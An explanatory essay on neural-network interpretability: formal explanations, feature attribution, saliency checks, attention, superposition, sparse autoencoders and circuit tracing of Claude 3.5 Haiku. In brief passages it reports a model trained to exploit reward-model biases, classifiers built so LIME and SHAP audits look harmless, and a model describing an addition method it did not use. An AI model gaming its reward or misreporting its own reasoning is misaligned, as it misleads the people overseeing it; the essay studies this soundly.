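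Testing each input separately doesn't show which inputs can safely be removed together. FAME calculates an upper limit on how much removing each input could reduce the network's margin above the threshold, then looks for the largest group of inputs whose limits add up to no more than that margin. With all inputs at 1, network 1's sum is 5, which is 2.5 above the threshold. Removing a or b could lower the sum by 2 and removing c could lower it by 1, so any one input can be removed, but no two can be removed together. In a deep network the limits may be too high, so the explanation may contain inputs that an exact method would have removed, but it is still sufficient.

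Boumazouza and colleagues used this method to produce what they describe as the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. A ResNet is a common design for image classifiers, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Exact methods are intractable for a network of this size, even though it is tiny compared with a current language model.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "sufficient" suggests, because it depends on ε, which the tester chooses. Suppose the inputs of network 1 can take any value from 0 to 1, and all three are 1. If each can fall by at most 0.4, the sum can't drop below 3, so the answer can't change and the minimal explanation contains no inputs. If each can fall by 0.6, fixing any one of them is enough, even c. If each can fall by 1, the explanation needs two inputs.

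For image classifiers, researchers often set ε to represent noise too faint for people to notice. An explanation then shows which pixels must stay unchanged for such noise not to change the answer, so Boumazouza and colleagues present these explanations as a way to understand why a prediction is robust or not. Most people who ask why a network labeled a picture a dog have larger changes in mind, such as removing the dog's ears, and a proof for faint noise doesn't cover those.

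A set of pixels is also harder to interpret than MACIE's rule about hair loss, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor or a driver. A set also doesn't show how much each input contributed, because an input is either in it or out of it. When network 1 accepts a case because "a and b" are enough, the explanation gives c no credit, although c supplied a fifth of the sum.

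## Do scores on the inputs show what decided the output?

Feature attribution methods would give c its share of the credit. For a single case, they give each part of the network's input a score for its contribution to the output. If a network diagnoses flu, for example, sneezing and headache might score in favour of the diagnosis and the lack of fatigue against it. For a picture, software usually displays the scores as a saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. These methods don't require knowing what any unit stands for, so they can be used on the unstructured networks that Diederich found hard to explain.

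### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradients are the weights. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that an input's gradient can be zero even when the output depends on that input. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

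Their solution, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

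### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It imagines adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes:

score of input i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For a network that outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, an input changes the output only when it comes second. Each input comes second in two of the six orders, so each scores one third.

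Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. However, the scores are unique only after someone defines what it means for an input to be absent.

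Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give very different results. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because the output equals that input all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

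### A simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, which fits a simple substitute model around a single case. LIME removes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and runs the original model on each altered version. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

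where L measures how far g departs from the original model f, counting versions close to the case x more heavily, and Ω penalises complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few words or patches, and the weights are the scores. So LIME aims for fidelity, but only in one neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier (not a neural network) that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers that would be useless elsewhere, and this could not be seen from its accuracy.

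LIME can't explain every decision. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no choice of patches will show that the tone decided the label. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the input being explained, there may be no weighted sum that fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

### Five scores for one decision

The table shows the scores these methods give for the two small networks used earlier to compare standards of faithfulness. One has weights 2, 2, 1 and the other has 1, 1, 1, and they give the same output for all eight combinations of 0s and 1s. Each input is 1 with a baseline of 0, and a yes counts as 1. The integrated gradients are for a slightly smoothed threshold, because a sudden jump has no gradient. The LIME scores come from a fit that counts all eight combinations equally.

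| Score | Network 1: a, b, c | Network 2: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the yes/no output | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Weight times input | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Shapley values | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Every row is correct about what it measures. Weight times input describes how each network builds up its sum, and it shows that a counted twice as much as c in network 1. The Shapley values describe how the answer depends on which inputs are present, which is the same across the networks. Sundararajan and colleagues want scores to be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input, a requirement they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that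 meet it. The requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input, but it rules out any score that would reveal different internal steps behind the same outputs.

Integrated gradients also meet the requirement, but their scores for the two networks differ because the path from the baseline passes through values between 0 and 1, where the networks give different outputs. For example, when a and b are 0.7 and c is 0, network 1 has a sum of 2.8 and outputs yes, while network 2 has a sum of 1.4 and outputs no. If the inputs are facts that are either true or false, the scores depend partly on cases that can't occur.

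LIME's fitted model adds a constant of −0.25 to the scores, so it predicts 1.25 for a case whose real output is 1. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for allowing such mismatches, and showed that weighting the altered versions of the input differently turns its scores into Shapley values.

Most of the table could mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed the answer. Both networks still answer yes when any one input is set to 0, but of the scores, only the gradients are zero.

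### What counts as an absent input?

Sarpong and Commey conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that every feature attribution method relies on assumptions. One of the most important is about what value should replace an absent input, since most networks need a number for every input.

Suppose a network approves loans based on income alone, with an output of 1 for high-income applicants and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, and they all live in one district, where no other applicants live. The average output is 0.5, so for a high-income applicant, Shapley values divide the remaining 0.5 between income and district. One version of Shapley values estimates the missing input from the known one. Since income can be inferred from district, each input scores 0.25. Another version fills in the missing input from a randomly chosen applicant, so income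 scores 0.5 and district scores 0.

A regulator who wants to know whether the network uses the district needs the second version. The first gives credit to a factor that merely correlates with the one the network uses, which is the mistake Rudin attributed to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the first way, but they also suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent, which leads to the second version.

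The second version runs the network on people who don't exist, such as high earners in the poorer district, and a dishonest lender could exploit this. Its program could check whether an application looks real, discriminate by race if it does, and apply a harmless rule if it doesn't. LIME and SHAP would then mostly describe the harmless rule, since most of the inputs they generate look artificial. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built biased classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. An auditor could respond by changing only the applicant's race in real applications. The altered applications would still look real, so the program would probably discriminate against them too.

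### Maps that survive the loss of the network's knowledge

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing even if it only reflects the image's edges, most of which are on the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produces strikingly similar maps. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

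In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. The maps changed for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers they had randomized.

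The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. The network could only guess on new images, since its training labels had nothing to do with the pictures. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The outline persists because the formula multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background shows up in the map of any network. A person looking at the map sees the digit, but the information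 about the network is in the signs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized these tests, showing that their results depend on the task. If an image contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it most, so similar maps are to be expected. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients.

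This reply justifies using guided backpropagation for some tasks, but it doesn't justify judging a map by how sensible it looks. Passing either test also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what they do. Researchers still use the first test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

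### Is attention an explanation?

Many language-processing networks already have an attention mechanism that gives each word something that looks like a score. These weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the words' internal vectors. A high weight doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered to the output.

Jain and Wallace argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using fairly simple recurrent networks. They found that attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with gradients and other measures of importance. They also found very different attention weights that left the network's prediction almost unchanged. If a network would have given the same answer while attending to other words, they reasoned, its attention can't faithfully explain that answer.

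Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed each attention weight as though it were independent of the parameters that compute it. The network might never produce the weights found this way. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such alternative weights did not perform as reliably as learned ones. They also questioned whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they held that attention may be one explanation among several.

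The second experiment is weaker than it seems. Suppose a network reads a film review that contains "brilliant" and "moving", and each word's vector pushes the verdict towards positive by 0.9. Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weighted total of 0.9, and so do 0.2 and 0.8. Shifting attention from one word to the other therefore doesn't change the verdict, even though attention to these two words, rather than to "by" or "and", produced it.

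The same calculation also gives a reason not to read the weights as scores, because a word with a high weight contributes nothing if its vector doesn't push the verdict either way. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights work as scores by removing words in order of importance and measuring how quickly the decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that ranking words by attention combined with gradients did better than ranking them by attention alone.

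Recent work on large language models also finds that the amount of attention an input receives is a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models that were told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where the model was most inclined to say the word, "Do not" received an average attention of 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, so attention did not distinguish success from failure. The paper describes attention as a signal of how information is routed, which doesn't directly show whether the model uses that information. In a much smaller experiment with 36 matched cases, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention. The one that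 received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Can scores predict the effect of a change?

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't be relied on to answer such questions. Suppose two networks take income as their only input, the baseline income is 0, and the applicant's is 1. The first network's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. The second network's output also starts at 0, but climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls, passing 1 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the output for the applicant minus the output for the baseline, which is 1 for both networks. But earning a little more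 would help the applicant with the first network and hurt her with the second.

The general theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The inputs can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
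- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as networks of reasonable size can.

Under these conditions, for any two kinds of behaviour a user might want to tell apart, a model of one kind can have the same scores as a model of the other, so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem does not apply to the two small networks if their inputs can only be 0 or 1. It also does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give correct answers.

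This result covers the worst case, which might rarely arise in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well each method's scores predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did well on images, though the features there were single pixels, which few users would ask about.

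Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow.

Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and see how the output changes. In one example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs will detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it tests the model's sensitivity directly.

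Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Plain gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough, and integrated gradients correctly divide the difference in output from the baseline among the features. The theorem shows that this division can't be used to predict the effect of a change. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring inputs separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

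Correlated inputs cause a different problem when people expect the same ranking from every trained network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and district carry the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate network that relies more on district. A ranking has to change between the two networks to be faithful to both. If it stays the same, it is either wrong about one of them or incomplete because it leaves the two inputs unranked. This matters less to the rejected applicant, who only needs to know about the network that rejected her, than to a researcher who wants to use the scores to learn about lending in general.

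### What the scores are good for in large models

With a large language model, the amount of computation also becomes a problem. Sundararajan and colleagues estimated that integrated gradients need 20 to 300 runs of a network. The number of runs needed for exact Shapley values roughly doubles with each additional input, so for a 1,000-word prompt, software has to estimate them from samples. The model also produces many words instead of a single verdict. Scoring every word of a 1,000-word prompt for its effect on every word of a 300-word answer would produce 300,000 scores, which somebody would then have to summarise.

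Barez and colleagues still find input scores useful for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to investigate further. A high score for a word that should be irrelevant, such as "Posting", is a good reason to remove the word and run the model again. This intervention tests whether the model relies on the word. But Barez and colleagues consider the scores insufficient for explaining how the model computed its answer. Even a correct score for "Posting" doesn't show whether the classifier treats the word as evidence by itself or only in combination with others. Researchers can apply the same calculations to a network's internal units, but a high score for unit 212 is of little use until they know what unit 212 represents.

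## Does an unstructured network contain separate reasons that can be found?

We can say what unit 212 represents only if the network contains separate, nameable items for its units to represent. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks contain no such items. They were writing about human belief, but their argument would also rule out the answers people want when they ask a network for its reasons.

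In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and that only one of these answers is correct. In doing so, we treat beliefs as separate states with content, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another, an assumption they call propositional modularity.

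The assumption holds for MYCIN, which either used rule 037 in a consultation or didn't. It also holds for semantic networks, because a modeller can delete the node for one proposition without changing the rest, and a search can end without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Sixteen statements in one set of weights

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, that doesn't meet it. Network A has 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. They trained it to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. Half of the input units encode the animal and half encode the property. The eleventh input unit, for example, is on for paws, fleas, legs and scales, so each of its weights can affect how the network judges nine of the 16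 statements.

All the network's knowledge is in 68 weights and five biases, and every answer depends on many of them. No part of the network represents only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues therefore argue that it "makes no sense" to ask whether that stored proposition helped cause a particular answer.

They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this statement would add one node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the new statement. Endlessly many other networks could also store the fact that dogs have fur, and they would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe.

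The network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set, and rejected "Cats have scales", so it had done more than memorise. A user might want the explanation that it accepted the first because dogs have legs and cats are like dogs. On this argument, nothing in the network could make that explanation true or false.

The argument explicitly excludes localist networks, like those Diederich worked with. It concludes only that if human memory works like Network A, then people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and it leaves open whether memory does work that way.

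The philosopher Daniel Haybron later replied that selected items of stored information can still explain what such a network does. He distinguished distribution from superposition, which here means storing many items in the same weights. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over a computer's memory, but each part still belongs to one sentence. Distribution alone therefore doesn't rule out such explanations, and any problem must come from superposition. Haybron sketched an account of causation, based on one by Andy Clark, in which these explanations remain informative even with superposition.

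Retraining Network A without "Dogs have legs" could show how that might be possible. If the new network rejected "Cats have legs", the missing statement would have made a difference to the answer, even though no single weight held it. This would be useful to know, but the test compares two networks, while the question about Clouseau concerns one train of thought.

Ramsey and colleagues took the word processor example from their critics, who pointed out that an expert could erase one sentence stored in scattered places and leave the others intact. Perhaps networks also use a separate, unnoticed code for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to the critics to show that one was likely.

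### More features than units

Researchers who look inside language models have been searching for something close to such a code. They usually find that single units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept gets its own direction, called a feature, which is a fixed proportion among the units' activations. (Haybron uses "superposition" for items that share weights rather than concepts that share activations.)

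Suppose two units have to represent three features, using the directions (1, 0) for penguins, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for Texas. To measure a feature, one multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and ignores the sum if it is negative.

- A text about penguins alone gives (1, 0). Penguins measure 1, and the other two come out at −0.5 and drop out.
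- A text about penguins and taxes gives (0.5, 0.87). Both features measure about 0.5, and Texas drops out.
- A text about all three gives (0, 0), and everything is lost.

This is the cross-talk that worried Feldman, but a network can tolerate it if few features are active at once, and most texts mention only a small fraction of all concepts. Neither unit has a meaning of its own. The second unit's activation rises for taxes and falls for Texas, so someone who examined the units one at a time would miss that together they distinguish the three concepts.

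Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic units can appear even when a network has enough units for all its features. Feature-finding methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

The best known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

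‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The columns of D are the feature directions. The first term measures the error in rebuilding h. The second penalises the total strength of the features, with weight λ. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training.

In the example, the activations (1, 0) equal one unit of penguins. They also equal two units of penguins plus one each of taxes and Texas, because the three directions cancel out. Both combinations rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is sparser. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. With λ at 0.2, the total is lowest when penguins has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Later versions of the method avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest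 features.

The formula doesn't specify what a feature means, so someone has to read the texts that activate it most strongly and label it. Software can do some of this, and some researchers train language models to describe activations in words. The formula also doesn't require that the first network use the feature for anything.

### Patching

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers intervene on it. Activation patching is the swap described earlier for the network that adds three numbers. If a researcher moves the activations h at one location from a prompt x′ into a run on a prompt x, then

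effect = m(x, with h(x) replaced by h(x′)) − m(x)

Here m is a number taken from the output, such as the difference between the model's scores for two words. To change one feature with direction d, the researcher adds (new strength − old strength) × d to the activations and leaves everything else unchanged. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the causal theory behind such tests to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation over internal representations.

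An effect of zero is hard to interpret. If Clouseau reasoned from both the hotel and the train, removing his belief about the hotel would leave his conclusion unchanged, even though the belief had contributed to it.

### From units to a graph of named steps

Patching tests a guess about where to look, but a large model has far too many places to guess from. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a substitute model to generate the guesses.

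Each layer of a transformer combines attention with an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, only a few of which are active at once (about a hundred per word). But it reproduces how an MLP transforms its input, while an autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one place in the network. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

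To study one prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that on this prompt the substitute gives exactly the original's output. The result is an attribution graph, in which each arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

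and the arrows into a feature add up to its input. This is the arithmetic of the imaginary log for unit 212, except that the entries now have names.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program keeps only the most influential parts. This cuts the number of features about tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and people then group features with similar labels by hand.

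### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They prompted it with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first, or memorised a similar sentence.

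In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes capital cities as the next word. Texas and "say a capital" together promote "Austin". Arrows also run directly from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's claims on the original model. They had fixed the features' labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

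Then they swapped the intermediate step from Texas to California. They found a group of features for California by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt.

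The swap doesn't show how much the Texas features contribute at their natural strength. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their usual value, and they had to activate some replacement features unusually strongly, especially when those features stood for something other than a U.S. state. Such swaps also don't always work. In a test on 25 poems, they activated features for a rhyme word before the model wrote its second line, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

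The evidence is still enough to answer a kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues considered senseless. Asking whether the model got to Austin through Texas is like asking whether Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the hotel, and the tests support answering yes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used the two-step route alongside the direct one, which corresponds to Clouseau reasoning from both beliefs.

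Another of their cases shows how two reasons can combine. Researchers had trained a model to satisfy supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from general cooking features, and only a little came from features for the scoring program's biases. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A list of the largest contributions would not have revealed that this minor influence decided the answer.

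Other groups have since repeated parts of this work. *ADAG* (2026) reports that an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, found very similar two-step circuitry for the same question. *ADAG* itself tries to automate the grouping and labelling that people had done by hand. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

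### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the substitute departs from the original, mostly on a small 18-layer research model.

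| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How often does the substitute, without error terms, predict the same next word? | 50% of test prompts |
| In one sample graph, how much of the influence on the output leads back through features to the words of the prompt? | 61%, with the rest starting from error terms |
| How well does one feature's influence on another in the graph predict the effect of removing it from the real model? | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
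| How similar are the effects of the same intervention in both models, one layer later? | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) |

The 50% figure covers only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. The similarity in the last row falls over further layers as small differences accumulate. An error term influences later features but has no label and no arrows leading into it, so an explanation that reaches one can't be traced back any further.

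The graphs also don't explain where attention goes, because they hold it fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature active on the words after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depended on where the attention went. Attention also matters for binding a new individual to a new fact, so these graphs are weakest on the questions Charniak raised.

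The substitute may also reach the same output through different steps from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small logical model whose real steps are known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. In the Dallas example, if a model computes Texas from Dallas in one layer and Austin from Texas in a later one, a transcoder feature for Dallas could write "Austin" directly into the later layer, giving the same output with fewer active features.

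This bias would hide a Texas step, so it gives no reason to doubt the one that Lindsey and colleagues found and then changed in the original model. But the direct arrows from Dallas to Austin could be partly a product of the method. Suppressing the Dallas features can't show whether they are, because it blocks both the direct route and the one through Texas.

### When the parts depend on the method

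The same paper gives preliminary evidence from real language models that a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders sometimes produce sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a mild form of this. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

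Features can also change when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from different random starting weights. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes. A related failure is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a Dallas feature might absorb the direction for Texas, so that the Texas feature stays off whenever a text mentions Dallas. The network would be the same, but a researcher using these features would see no Texas step.

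Unstable features weaken claims about what the network contains more than claims about a single intervention. The swap to Sacramento worked on the original model, regardless of what another training run of the autoencoder might have found. But "the model has a Texas feature" suggests that the network itself makes that division, and a division that appears in one run but not the next may come from the autoencoder.

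Even when a circuit passes its tests, other circuits incompatible with it may pass them too, as the 2025 experiments on small networks showed. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about single features. Researchers found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal only in that direction, or that the direction fully captures refusal.

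### What remains of the 1990 argument

Ramsey and colleagues had asked for evidence that a hidden code was likely. Some now exists for large language models, at least in the traced cases, but it concerns directions in activation space, which they had considered and rejected as a way to store beliefs. They said that an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, whereas you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about kangaroos. By this standard, the active Texas features are a passing thought. The lasting belief would be that Dallas is in Texas, and the Sacramento swap doesn't show that the model stores this separately from its other information.

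The best candidate for a stored belief is the connection from the Dallas features to the Texas features. Ramsey and colleagues allowed that in a localist network, a strong connection between two meaningful units might count as the proposition that one thing goes with the other. But this connection belongs to the substitute. In the original model, it corresponds to a sum over many paths, calculated with attention fixed for one prompt. A better test would be to erase the fact about Dallas from the original model and check that its other knowledge is intact, as the critics proposed for the word processor. Barez and colleagues discuss methods for this kind of editing as a practical use of the field.

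The model's temporary activations may be enough for someone who wants to know which steps led it to answer "Austin". "Because Dallas is in Texas" can accurately describe those steps even if the weights that store this fact also store thousands of others. Haybron's conclusion looks right in this respect, although the evidence for it comes from activations and he was defending explanations by stored information.

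The claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing describable in common is also somewhat weaker now. Claude and Llama, models from different companies, both seem to find the state before the capital. Barez and colleagues see support for the view that separately trained models often arrive at similar algorithms, but they consider the evidence weaker for the stronger view that the models' internal representations are alike too.

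None of this shows that Network A has a hidden code. With four hidden units and 16 statements, it may be just what its designers said it was. The same could be true of parts of a large model. When tracing fails, as it does for most prompts, researchers often can't tell whether their tools missed the separate steps or there were none. Barez and colleagues cite substantial evidence that some representations don't follow the pattern of one direction per concept. They also note that few studies have looked at concepts that matter to a model but match no human category. Some researchers therefore train networks with few connections from the start, so that there is less to untangle. In ordinary models, even when researchers have good evidence for a step, the model may not be able to report it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model did an addition, the steps they found were not the ones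 the model described.

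## Are language models' own accounts of their decisions faithful?

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Their attribution graph showed a different method. One group of features used the rough sizes of the two numbers to estimate a sum of about 92. Another group used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Combining these results gave 95, and nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1.

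The model's account was still partly right. The 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit, and the school method correctly predicts the model's answer for every sum the model gets right. But the account was false about the steps in between, because the model described the school method rather than the one it had used.

It gave this account after the answer, because someone asked for it. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Companies train "reasoning models" to do this at length. A language model generates each word from everything it has written so far, so reasoning written first can influence the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't. One can ask whether either kind of text names the factors that influenced the answer. For reasoning written first, one can also ask whether the answer depends on it.

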